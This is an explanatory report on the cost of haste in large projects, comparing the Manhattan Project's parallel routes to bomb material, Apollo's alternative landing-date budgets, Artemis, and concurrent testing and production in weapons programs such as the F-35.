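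The size of the cut in duration matters as much. In the example of Teece's curve, the elasticity at 40 months is 0.2. If it stayed at 0.2, the company could halve the duration to 20 months for 15 percent more money. On the curve, finishing in 22 months costs two and a half times as much as finishing in 40, and finishing in 20 is impossible. A manager asked only about a schedule a month or two shorter could give an accurate answer that fits both the curve and a constant elasticity of 0.2.

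## The costs of the Manhattan Project

Unlike those industrial projects, the Manhattan Project was a crash program that depended on solving several open problems at once. The US Army took charge of it in 1942, and its scientists tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The added cost of its haste can only be estimated, because there was no slower version to compare it with.

### The accounts through 1945

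Brookings, a research institute in Washington, published the project's costs through December 1945 by site. The figures are in dollars of the time.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation | $478 million | 25% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by thermal diffusion | $16 million | 1% |
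| Clinton Laboratories, Oak Ridge | Trial production of plutonium | $27 million | 1% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | Serving all the Oak Ridge plants | $156 million | 8% |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up material for the reactors | $27 million | 1% |
| Special operating materials | Mostly uranium, also graphite and fluorine | $103 million | 5% |
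| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | | $37 million | 2% |
| Total | | $1,890 million | |

Wellerstein (2013) reports in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80 percent of the money went into producing the material for the bombs. Plant, which he takes to mean construction and other one-time purchases, accounted for 73 percent of the total. The project was mostly an effort to build factories, so a cheaper version would have had to build fewer of them or spend less on each.

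The total is uncertain. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history published by the US Department of Energy, estimates it at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, roughly a sixth more.

Both figures are far above the early estimates. In November 1941, a scientific committee thought that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, and the plan that President Roosevelt approved in December 1942 listed $500 million in costs. Haste explains only part of the growth. During 1942, physicists doubled their estimate of the material needed for a bomb, and in July 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much as earlier estimates.

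### Routes to bomb material

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1 percent heavier. Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235, and each enrichment plant used the difference in weight in a different way.

At K-25, pumps pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily, so repeating the step many times makes the gas richer in uranium-235. Y-12 sent streams of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more, and caught the two kinds in separate containers. S-50 held a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules collected near the hot pipe.

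Hanford's reactors avoided this problem by turning uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that chemists could separate from the uranium. The reactors needed a material to slow the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going. Hanford used graphite, and the heavy water plants supplied an alternative in case graphite failed.

### Why the project built them all

Expert opinion about the best way to produce material for a bomb changed repeatedly. In 1941 a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the alternatives. In May 1942, the American scientific leaders could not tell which of four methods, including a high-speed centrifuge, was most promising, and recommended pursuing all four. That autumn they considered funding only the electromagnetic method. They dropped the centrifuge in November because its parts kept failing. Weeks later, a review committee ranked gaseous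 diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter. The Army wanted DuPont to build the plutonium plants, but the company thought plutonium had little chance of reaching mass production by 1945.

American leaders feared that Germany was ahead, so they didn't want to wait for the experts to agree. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told reactor designers in October 1942 that time was more valuable than money and that they should pursue several approaches if no design stood out. The Manhattan District, the Army organization he headed, later wrote in its secret history that it generally considered any expenditure justified if it would definitely bring greater speed. Managers had to postpone cost-saving measures that threatened even a brief delay.

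### Decisions that saved time

Running several routes in parallel was the largest expense caused by haste, at roughly $1 billion by the calculation below. The project also spent $27 million on heavy water plants as insurance for its $390 million investment at Hanford, but never needed their output on a large scale during the war.

Groves also had plants built before the research behind them was complete. According to OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office, K-25's designers could not finish their plans in March 1943 because nobody had developed the barriers. Construction began at the end of May anyway. Early in 1944 the project still had no usable barrier, and if the search for one had failed, most of the $512 million would have been wasted. The Manhattan District limited its risk in August 1943 by leaving out the upper stages of the plant. This lowered the planned share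 of uranium-235 in K-25's output from 90 percent to 36 percent, and Y-12 would finish the enrichment.

Y-12 went from the laboratory to full scale without a pilot plant. In late 1943 the magnet coils in its first production unit short-circuited because rust and sediment had got into the cooling oil. Groves shut the unit down and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The accounts don't list the cost of these repairs separately, but the delay used up some of the time that skipping the pilot plant had saved.

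DuPont insisted on a trial plutonium plant at Oak Ridge, which cost $27 million, 7 percent of what the project spent at Hanford. The trial showed that a chemical process planned for Hanford would not work in the concentration stage, and engineers replaced it. It also revealed an impurity in the plutonium that ruled out the simplest bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of material into another.

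Scientists abandoned the gun design for a plutonium bomb in July 1944, when construction of the $390 million plant at Hanford was well advanced. The plant's output could then be used only in an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Los Alamos had started studying implosion as a low-priority alternative to the gun, and that small parallel effort kept the plant from becoming useless.

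The project also hired quickly, and had about 125,000 workers in June 1944, 22 months after the Army set up the Manhattan District. An average of 20 percent of Hanford's construction workers left each month. The whole project had hired about 610,000 people by the end of 1946. The accounts don't list the cost of this turnover separately. Hanford reduced turnover by raising pay and adding recreational facilities, as the theory of scarce labor predicts.

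Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind Y-12's magnets. Because the silver was a loan, the project's accounts presumably leave out its value.

### What one route would have saved

A program limited to one route could have avoided about half the spending. The table includes the $440 million that all the routes shared, such as Los Alamos, raw materials and overhead, and excludes the plants for the other routes.

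| Route kept | Remaining cost | Saving | When it might have supplied a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $952 million | $937 million | Probably 1946 |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12) | $918 million | $972 million | August 1945 or later |
| Plutonium (Hanford and its trial plant) | $857 million | $1,032 million | July 1945 |

The dates in the last column are based on what each plant achieved. K-25 started producing in March 1945 but did not make uranium pure enough for a bomb until late 1946. It could have done so earlier by itself if the Army had kept the upper stages. The Army was designing upper stages again in early 1945 but cancelled them in March because combining K-25 with Y-12 would be quicker.

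Y-12 depended on that combination. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructed the shipments of enriched uranium to Los Alamos. They averaged 0.21 kilograms a day in the month to May 20, 1945, and 0.34 from then until July 17. In mid-July they reached a total of 64 kilograms, the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. At the slower rate, that amount would have been ready about a month later. Some of the increase came from improvements to Y-12 itself, but K-25 was already supplying partly enriched uranium in the spring, so Y-12 alone might have taken even longer.

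In hindsight, the plutonium route looks like the better value. The July test and the Nagasaki bomb both used plutonium, and by Wellerstein's estimate Hanford had produced enough for about five bombs by the end of August. Oak Ridge would not have had enough uranium for a second bomb of the Hiroshima type until mid-September. But in the summer of 1944 the plutonium bomb's implosion design seemed unlikely to work, and Groves was more confident of delivering a uranium bomb by August 1, 1945. A sponsor who had chosen plutonium alone in 1942 would have spent less than half as much, but by 1944 its only design would have been in doubt.

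### What became of the plants

The savings in the table also do not count what the plants produced after the war. By the end of 1946, Oak Ridge had shipped enough enriched uranium for 17 bombs of the Hiroshima type. Brookings divides the project's cost by the four bombs it had produced by August 1945, which gives $5 billion per bomb in 1996 dollars. This assigns the whole cost of the factories to their first few weeks of useful output.

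In the spring of 1945 the Army authorized an addition to K-25 called K-27, which engineers designed as an almost exact copy of part of K-25. Its first units ran less than six months after construction began, while K-25 had taken about 21 months to produce its first output. K-27 was smaller and also needed no new research.

By December 1946, the two plants together were producing uranium with more than 93 percent uranium-235, pure enough to go directly to Los Alamos. The Manhattan District then cut Y-12's separation plant to a single production unit, mainly for development work, and expected to save more than $2 million a month. Y-12's $478 million therefore brought enriched uranium forward by at most 16 months, from December 1946 to August 1945, or about $30 million for each month gained. The actual cost per month was probably higher, because K-25 would have reached that purity sooner if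 the Army had pressed for it during the war.

K-25 and four other large buildings on its site continued to enrich uranium after the war, according to Oak Ridge Today (2019). Only the concrete slab of the K-25 building is left, and a second article in Oak Ridge Today (2019) reported that the National Park Service would manage it.

The accounts exclude what the Army Air Forces spent modifying 46 bombers and training their crews, which Brookings estimates at $76 million in 1996 dollars, or about $7 million at the time. They also stop in 1945, so they omit the cost of demolishing K-25 and cleaning up radioactive waste at Hanford. Hanford kept making plutonium after the war, so only part of its cleanup cost is due to the wartime program.

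### Trying the routes in turn

A cautious sponsor with plenty of time would have tried one route and moved to the next only if the first failed, as in Scherer's model of parallel approaches. The table applies the model to the project's costs. It assumes that each route takes 31 months, the time from Roosevelt's approval to the first test, and that the sponsor starts with the cheapest. Building all three at once costs $1.85 billion, excluding S-50 and the heavy water plants.

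| Chance that each route works | Chance that at least one works | Expected cost in turn | Expected time in turn | Extra cost of building all at once | Time-cost elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | $1.57 billion | 76 months | 18% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 88% | $1.22 billion | 54 months | 51% | 0.7 |
| 80% | 99% | $0.97 billion | 38 months | 90% | 3.0 |

As Scherer's model implies, haste adds most to the cost when success is likely. Nobody knew the odds, but the disagreements of 1942 suggest that they looked closer to those in the first two rows of the table, so building in parallel may have added between a fifth and a half to the expected cost.

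This estimate is rough because the model treats the routes as independent, although all of them depended on Los Alamos designing a working bomb. The model also treats each route as either a success or a failure, while the uranium plants were partial successes that worked in combination. S-50, the thermal diffusion plant, is the clearest example. The project's leaders had rejected thermal diffusion in 1940 and again in 1942, and it could enrich uranium only slightly. In 1944 Groves ordered a plant built within 90 days to supply Y-12, using steam from K-25's power station. The plant cost less than 1 percent of the project's total.

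Each route's recorded cost also includes the expense of building it quickly, with unfinished designs, heavy turnover and repairs. A patient sponsor would have avoided some of this expense too, so the table probably understates the saving from going slowly. The size of the understatement is unknown because no country built these plants at a normal pace.

The Manhattan Project was expensive, but its cost was small compared with what the United States spent on the war. In 1996 dollars, Brookings puts the project at about $21.6 billion and the American war effort at about $3.3 trillion. The country was at war for 45 months, so it spent about $2.4 billion a day, and the project cost about as much as nine days of war. Historians still disagree about how far the bombs shortened the war. But the officials who approved every route in 1942 were also trying to prevent Germany from getting the bomb first,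 and by Scherer's rule that danger alone could justify paying for several routes that might prove unnecessary.

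## Apollo's costs and its alternative landing dates

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing people on the Moon by the end of the decade. In late 1962 NASA and the Bureau of the Budget, which drew up the president's spending plans, estimated what the landing would cost for four different target dates. Nobody worked out during the war what a slower Manhattan Project would have cost.

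### Four dates for one landing

David Bell, the Bureau's director, gave Kennedy the estimates in a *Memorandum for the President*, which NASA's *Supporting Documents* dates to November 13, 1962. The table shows the funds Congress would have to provide in each fiscal year, in billions of dollars. Fiscal years then began in July, so more than four months of fiscal 1963 had already passed.

| Target date | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | Total |
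|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 14.7 |
| Late 1967 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1966 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 16.9 |

NASA's existing target was late 1967. Adding the $1.3 billion for fiscal 1962 to that plan's cost gives $16.4 billion, the same cost through 1967 that Dwayne Day reports in NASA's *Background and Analysis* (2002). Both faster plans needed Congress to approve more money partway through fiscal 1963.

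The total for the fastest plan may be too low. In an October 29 letter from its administrator, James Webb, NASA (1962) estimated that a late-1966 landing would need about $900 million more in fiscal 1963, $800 million more in fiscal 1964, and 10 to 15 percent more over the next three years. The first two amounts match the Bureau's figures. But for the next three years, the Bureau had $7.9 billion for the late-1966 plan and $7.8 billion for the late-1967 plan, a difference of only about 1 percent.

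Most of the mismatch comes from fiscal 1967. For 1965 and 1966 together, the Bureau's figures for the fastest plan are 15 percent higher, but in 1967 they drop to $1.0 billion instead of $1.8 billion. The Bureau may have expected spending to fall after the landing. By NASA's percentages, the fastest plan would cost $17.6 billion to $18.0 billion, 16 to 19 percent more than the late-1967 plan. By the Bureau's figures, it would cost 12 percent more.

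### What a crash program required

Webb described the late-1967 plan as a vigorous effort but not a crash program. A late-1966 landing would require "a crash, high-risk effort". NASA would have to fly the first crew in the Apollo command module, the capsule that carried the astronauts, in November 1964 instead of May 1965. It would also have to launch a crew on its largest rocket, later named Saturn V, in June 1966, a year earlier than planned.

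The plan used all three of Peck and Scherer's ways to trade money for time. Contractors would hire quickly, work much more overtime and run two or three shifts a day. Engineers would test all the rocket's stages in parallel and put heavy effort into subsystems very early. They would also develop alternative versions of some components at the same time, in case the first choice failed. Even so, the schedule left no room for a significant failure in a test or a flight.

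Bell advised Kennedy against the crash program. NASA thought it might bring the first landing attempt forward by as much as a year, but Bell wrote that it would create enormous management problems. Neither he nor NASA thought an earlier success was certain enough to justify the cost. American intelligence had found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a rocket large enough for a landing, or the techniques to assemble a lunar spacecraft in orbit. Day adds that the Soviets had not yet committed themselves to a landing. By Scherer's rule, a more distant rival makes an earlier date worth less.

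The late-1968 plan would have taken $0.9 billion off the fiscal 1964 budget, which was under pressure from other programs. But NASA would have had to draw up a new schedule and disrupt work already under way. Bell thought the plan was about the slowest that could still meet Kennedy's deadline, because experience showed that target dates could slip by as much as a year. He recommended keeping the late-1967 date.

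### Would $440 million save six months?

The main dispute within NASA was about the mid-1967 date. Brainerd Holmes, who ran the agency's human spaceflight programs, wanted more than $400 million in extra funds for fiscal 1963. When Webb refused to ask Congress for the money, Holmes proposed taking it from other programs, including space science. Webb refused that too. Holmes complained to journalists and members of Congress, and then told Kennedy directly that more money could speed up the landing.

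Kennedy called a meeting on November 21, 1962, and taped most of it. According to the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Holmes presented a chart showing that an extra $427 million would move the landing from October 1967 up to May 1967. Kennedy rounded the sum up and asked Webb whether he agreed that $440 million would save six months.

Webb said planners could "go through the PERT system" and produce a schedule four to six months shorter, but he didn't think big programs worked that way. Spending the money sooner would let engineers learn more early on and give some insurance against delay, but it would also mean abruptly expanding an effort that involved thousands of people, with no certainty that Congress would pay for it. Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official, added that a crash program that runs into trouble can take longer to sort out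 than a better-paced one.

Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy, supported this with the example of Project Mercury, NASA's first program to put people in space. The agency had scheduled 18 to 24 months for it and took 39. A structural problem in the Atlas rocket took six to eight months to solve, and a guidance failure forced NASA to destroy another rocket in flight. Larger crews could perhaps have repaired such faults faster, but the schedule had not allowed for them.

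Webb also distrusted the contractors' offers to work faster. Boeing had 3,900 people scheduled to work on the first stage of the big Saturn rocket and offered to assign 7,000. Webb expected the smaller workforce to build a better stage. McDonnell, which was building the two-person Gemini spacecraft, wanted to spend $25 million a month, but NASA had allowed $16 million. Both companies had spare staff, and McDonnell hoped to sell Gemini craft to the Air Force. Webb said that accepting such offers throughout the program could raise NASA's yearly budget from about $6 billion to $7 billion or $7.5 billion.

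Kennedy asked whether the extra money would be insurance against a six-month slip, and Webb partly agreed. Holmes later told the meeting that his program was already short of money for work it should be doing. Day writes that Holmes privately feared the existing date would slip without the extra funds. Webb thought the late-1967 plan was sound, so he and Holmes disagreed about whether NASA could keep to its schedule without more money, as well as about how much it would cost to land sooner.

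Kennedy put a high value on speed. He told the meeting that the program was "in a sense a race" and that finishing second by six months would be very serious. He also wanted the lunar landing to have priority over everything else NASA did. Webb replied in *James E. Webb's Letter to President Kennedy of 30 November 1962* that the missing $400 million equaled NASA's funding for all its major hardware and flight missions outside the lunar program, plus its support for universities. Canceling these would end the weather and communications satellites and every planetary flight, he wrote, but would save only a small fraction of the $400 million because NASA had already committed considerable effort to them that year.

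Webb thought securing the fiscal 1964 budget was more important than seeking extra money for 1963, because a fight over the extra money could turn Congress against later requests. Seamans later recalled another objection, that NASA could not grow any faster efficiently. Congress had already raised NASA's budget from $1.8 billion to $3.7 billion in a year. Kennedy did not add money or order a faster schedule, and Holmes resigned in June 1963.

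### A flat curve that turns steep

By the Bureau's figures, the time-cost curve is almost flat from late 1968 back to mid-1967 and rises sharply for earlier dates. Moving the landing from late 1968 to late 1967 adds $0.4 billion, or about $30 million for each month saved. Moving it to mid-1967 adds nothing more to the total, because the government would spend $0.4 billion more in fiscal 1963 and $0.4 billion less in 1965 and 1966. Moving it another six months, to late 1966, adds $1.8 billion, or $300 million a month.

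At the mid-1967 pace, the program would have spent an average of about $275 million a month from November 1962. The elasticity at the fast end is therefore about 1, or 1.3 to 1.5 with NASA's higher percentages. Both results fall in the range of 1 to 2 that Graves found in published estimates for industrial projects.

It is doubtful that the six months would have been free, because Holmes told Kennedy that the later years would need the same funds on either schedule. If he was right, the mid-1967 plan would have cost $427 million more in total, or about $70 million for each month saved. That is still less than a quarter of the cost of each month saved under the crash plan.

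The figures also stop at the end of fiscal 1967, in June 1967. By then the late-1966 plan would have reached the Moon and the mid-1967 plan would have been about to, but the late-1967 plan would have had about six months to go and the late-1968 plan about 18. The Bureau's totals leave out that later spending, so they understate the cost of the slower plans. The next table makes a rough correction by assuming that after June 1967 each plan spent at half its fiscal 1967 rate until the landing.

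| Target date | Funds through June 1967 | Assumed later spending | Cost to the landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1968 | $14.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Late 1967 | $15.1 billion | $0.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Mid-1967 | $15.1 billion | $0 | $15.1 billion |
| Late 1966 | $16.9 billion | $0 | $16.9 billion |

With this correction, the minimum efficient time is close to mid-1967, which Bell called the "optimum" schedule. Stretching the program to late 1968 adds $1.2 billion, and hurrying it to late 1966 adds $1.8 billion. The result depends on the assumption about later spending. If the late-1968 plan had continued at its full fiscal 1967 rate, it would have cost nearly $18 billion, more than the Bureau's figure for the crash plan. The crash plan's total also includes a few months of spending after its landing, so its premium is probably a little smaller than the table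 shows.

Officials produced these estimates in a few weeks. Webb emphasized that the late-1966 figures did not come from detailed plans and that NASA would need its main contractors to do a much more thorough study. He also gave any target date that far ahead no better than an even chance. The four plans are still unusually good evidence on the time-cost tradeoff, because they describe the same landing by the same agency on different schedules. Teece's survey of factory projects made a similar comparison, but NASA's officials, unlike the managers he surveyed, had not yet built anything like what they were pricing.

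### How the plans turned out

Astronauts first landed on the Moon on July 20, 1969, more than a year and a half after the late-1967 target and about two and a half years after the crash date. Holmes had been right that the schedule was slipping. His successor, George Mueller, reviewed the program and concluded in September 1963 that, at its current pace, the first landing might not take place until 1971.

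Mueller saved time by changing the test program instead of asking for more money. NASA had planned to add new parts to the Saturn rockets from one flight to the next. He ordered "all-up" testing, in which every stage is live on the first flight. He cut the uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, of which NASA flew two, and he canceled the crewed flights on the smaller Saturn I. The change probably saved money too, because fewer test flights required fewer rockets. It also increased the risk, because a failure on a flight with everything new would have been harder to diagnose.

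Day argues that even a large increase in funding in 1962 would not have produced an earlier landing. The last part to be ready was the lunar module, the small craft that carried two astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface and back. A module capable of landing was not available until the summer of 1969. Day thinks it took so long because its designers had to solve basic technical problems, not because they were short of staff.

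If he is right, the shortest possible duration was longer than any of the four plans allowed, and no amount of money would have made a landing possible in 1966 or 1967. The lunar module cost $2.4 billion, less than a tenth of the program's cost. Much of the extra $427 million would have gone to rocket contractors and to flying Gemini missions earlier, but neither the rockets nor Gemini was on the critical path.

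Day's conclusion is a hindsight judgment, and he doesn't consider every way of spending the money. A second team working on a different lunar module might have solved the technical problems sooner, as in Scherer's model of parallel approaches. In late 1962 NASA was also unsure how much money the module would get and when, so a firm commitment might have brought the module forward a little. Neither step would plausibly have saved two and a half years.

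The Bureau's estimates were also wrong about spending. All four plans had it peaking in fiscal 1964 and then falling, although Bell doubted that it would fall as much as planned in 1965. It peaked in 1966. Dryden warned Kennedy that almost every program so far had cost two to three times its first estimate, and Seamans said he would be surprised if Apollo grew by more than 60 percent. These expected errors were several times larger than the differences between the four plans, which were at most $2.2 billion. An error that raised the cost of every plan equally would not change their order, but the crash plan was the most likely to exceed its estimate because it left no room for failed tests.

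### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee during a launch rehearsal in the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew. Day writes that the fire set the schedule back by more than a year. If haste caused the fire, hurrying saved NASA less time than it seemed to, and Seamans's warning about crash programs applied even to the slower plan that Kennedy chose.

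The schedule may have contributed to the Apollo 1 fire, but one accident with several causes is not enough to determine how much risk the pace added. Webb had told Kennedy that NASA deliberately set dates that were "difficult, but not impossible" so that everyone would work hard, and engineers under such pressure may put off fixing problems. But the cabin was also full of pure oxygen and had a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. NASA had used pure oxygen in Mercury and Gemini too, so a slower program might have made the same choice. The first crewed flight was also more than a year and a half behind its original date, which gave engineers more time with the spacecraft than they had planned.

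The fire's effect on the landing date is also unclear. If no lunar module was ready before the summer of 1969, the program would have had to wait for one anyway. The fire would then have delayed the landing by much less than a year, unless the safety changes made after it also slowed the module.

### The final accounts

Apollo's cost was uncertain for a long time. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration, found notes from an undated meeting of NASA cost analysts who could not agree on it. Their figures typically differed by 15 to 20 percent. To reconstruct the cost, Dreier went back to NASA's yearly budget requests, which list what the agency had committed two years earlier (Dreier 2019, *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*). The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives the results.

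| Item, 1960–1973 | Cost at the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | $8.1 billion | $99 billion |
| Rockets | $9.4 billion | $118 billion |
| Development and operations | $3.1 billion | $32 billion |
| Ground facilities, salaries and overhead | $5.2 billion | $60.5 billion |
| Total for Apollo | $25.8 billion | $309 billion |
| Gemini and robotic lunar missions | $2.2 billion | $29 billion |
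| Total lunar effort | $28 billion | $338 billion |

Some accounts put the cost at about $20 billion because they count only the first three rows. The often repeated figure of $19.4 billion also leaves out nearly $1 billion of those direct costs. NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, within 2 percent of Dreier's total.

Webb told Kennedy in 1962 that the lunar program would cost less than $20 billion. If he meant the whole effort, including Gemini, the final cost was at least 40 percent higher, which is within the limit Seamans gave. The comparison is rough, because the final accounts also cover five further landings and Webb didn't say how many flights he had included.

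Estimates adjusted for inflation differ more. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a Congressional Research Service report, puts Apollo at about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Consumer prices rose by about half between 2008 and 2025, which would bring that to roughly $150 billion, half of Dreier's $309 billion. Dreier adjusted for inflation with an index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than other prices, and he also counted facilities and staff.

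### Comparing Apollo with Artemis

NASA's current program to return people to the Moon, Artemis, looks like a slower version of Apollo. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) calculated in March that Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, and projected that Artemis would spend about $105 billion by a landing in 2028. Apollo landed about eight years after Kennedy's commitment, and Artemis would land about eleven years after the 2017 presidential directive that made the Moon its goal. If these were two points on one time-cost curve, the elasticity would be more than 3.

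Apollo and Artemis are not on the same time-cost curve, because Artemis engineers started with Apollo's experience, existing launch sites and a commercial space industry that sells rockets at fixed prices, all of which make a landing cheaper at any speed. Counting Artemis from 2017 also leaves out NASA's earlier spending on the Orion capsule and the Space Launch System rocket, which it had begun years before. Including those years would make Artemis look both slower and more expensive.

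Dreier focuses on when the money arrived. Apollo's funding grew tenfold in its first few years and reached about $42 billion a year in 2025 dollars, while NASA's staff grew from about 10,000 to nearly 35,000. Artemis has received an average of about $6 billion a year, and for most of the program that amount stayed the same regardless of engineering problems. Eleven years at that rate would total $66 billion, so the projected $105 billion must include much higher spending near the end or a wider set of projects.

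The Planetary Society argues that a space program without enough early money leaves hard problems unsolved, misses its deadlines and ends up costing more. By that argument, Artemis would be taking longer than its minimum efficient time. Consistent with this, NASA's inspector general found that contracts for Artemis hardware that NASA has since canceled had reached $5.9 billion, after large cost increases and long delays (Dinner, 2026, *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds*). But poor management and changes of plan can raise costs at any speed, and the audit doesn't show what faster funding would have saved.

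The 2028 date is also only a target. In October 2026 NASA described plans to test its lunar landers in Earth orbit on Artemis III in 2027 and to land on the Moon on the next mission a year later. China aims to land astronauts by 2030. Partly to protect its date, NASA is paying both SpaceX and Blue Origin to develop a lander. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, program manager Jeremy Parsons said the agency will wait as long as possible before choosing between them.

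Apollo had a single lunar module design, so delays to it held up the whole program. Artemis has two landers and can still land on time if one is late. But both landers depend on the same rocket and capsule to bring the astronauts, so a serious delay to the rocket or capsule would hold up the landing.

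## Missiles, weapons and vaccines developed in a hurry

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both reached their goals, but not all crash programs do. The US military has hurried many other weapons by starting production before testing ended, and some of them never worked. In 2020 the federal government took a similar risk with COVID-19 vaccine factories.

### Building weapons before testing ends

Overlapping testing and production saves time because the factory doesn't wait for test results. Suppose testing a new fighter takes three years. If production starts after one year, the first squadron can have its aircraft two years sooner. But every aircraft built during those two years has the flaws that later tests reveal.

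If a factory delivers 40 aircraft a year and the last test exposes a weak wing joint two years into production, 80 aircraft need a refit. At $5 million each, the refits cost $400 million, whereas building the stronger joint into 80 new aircraft might cost $80 million. If a test had exposed the weak joint six months into production, only 20 aircraft would need the refit. The cost of overlapping testing with production therefore depends heavily on how early the most revealing tests take place.

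Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, noted that overlapping development and production can save money too, by reducing overheads and changes of plan. He also mentioned less admirable motives. Managers may want to see the weapon delivered before they move to another job, and contractors want the government to commit production money early.

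### The 1988 study of 14 weapons

Glass studied 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the troops. He measured overlap as the share of operational testing, in which soldiers try production versions under realistic conditions, that remained when the Pentagon approved production. If the tests last 12 months and approval comes after four, the overlap is 67 percent. He compared each weapon's overlap with its delay in entering service and with the growth in its unit cost, adjusted for inflation and changes in quantity.

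| Overlap | Weapons | Average overlap | Average unit cost, as a share of the original estimate | Average delay, as a share of the planned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288% | 49% |
| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Weapons with more overlap tended to exceed their cost estimates by more, but the relationship was weak. Overlap accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth and almost none of the variation in delay. With only 14 weapons, chance alone would produce a link with cost that strong nearly one time in five. A 1977 review of 62 programs by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had also found no link between overlap and meeting goals.

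Glass measured delay against each program's own plan, so these results do not show whether overlap saves time. A program with heavy overlap that plans to take six years and slips by 49 percent takes about nine. A program with little overlap that plans to take nine years and slips by 59 percent takes about 14.

Glass suggested that the Pentagon prepare a second plan with little or no overlap for its most important hurried programs and update it as engineers learned more. Congress could then compare the two plans, much as Kennedy could compare four dates for the Moon landing. Because such plans would take a lot of work, Glass suggested limiting them to a few programs.

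### Refitting the F-35

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions for the United States and its allies. The Pentagon began the program in 2001 with heavy overlap between development and production. Production started in 2006, but the Pentagon did not complete the original development program until 2024. According to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the Pentagon would have spent $56.1 billion on 285 aircraft by the end of 2016, before testing was complete.

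The Pentagon estimated each year what it would cost to fix those aircraft.

| Estimate | Known problems | Problems it expected tests to find | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.19 billion | $0.50 billion | $1.69 billion |
| 2016 | $1.4 billion | $0.37 billion | $1.77 billion |

Drew, an aviation journalist, reported the 2015 figures, and GAO reported the 2016 figures. The estimate had already fallen by nearly $1 billion between 2012 and 2014, according to Inside Defense. At $1.77 billion, the refits would cost about $6 million for each of the 285 aircraft, or about 3 percent of their price.

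This figure is probably too low, because the program planned to stop counting refit costs in the same way after 2016, although testing continued. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found 475 unresolved cases in which Lockheed Martin had delivered aircraft that did not meet the contract's requirements, for example because parts cracked or corroded early. Program officials attributed such cases largely to the deliberate overlap. In June 2025 they requested more than $283 million to correct some of them, along with other defects.

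The estimates also leave out aircraft that the military decides not to fix. According to *21 billion worth of F-35 concurrency orphans*, by the spending watchdog POGO, 108 early Air Force jets had cost about $14.1 billion and would never be fully combat capable without further upgrades. That cost is eight times the official refit estimate, but it overstates the loss because pilots can still train in these jets.

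The estimated cost of refits is less than 2 percent of the F-35's cost overrun. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017) reported that the program was more than $104 billion over its original estimate and more than five years behind schedule, and named overlap as a significant contributor. If overlap added much more than the cost of refits, it did so indirectly, for example through redesign and disrupted production. GAO also blamed starting the program without enough knowledge of its technology, and nobody has separated the effects of the two causes.

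The F-35 program later repeated the overlap with a computer upgrade. By May 2025 the Pentagon had accepted 174 new jets that could not fight because the upgrade was unfinished, and it was withholding about $5 million of the price of each. In June 2026 the program's chief confirmed that the Marine Corps had accepted six jets without radar while it waited for a newer radar, according to Military Times' *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system* (2026). The Pentagon blocked publication of the 2026 edition of the annual report on F-35 production, according to Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026). Further official figures may therefore be harder to obtain.

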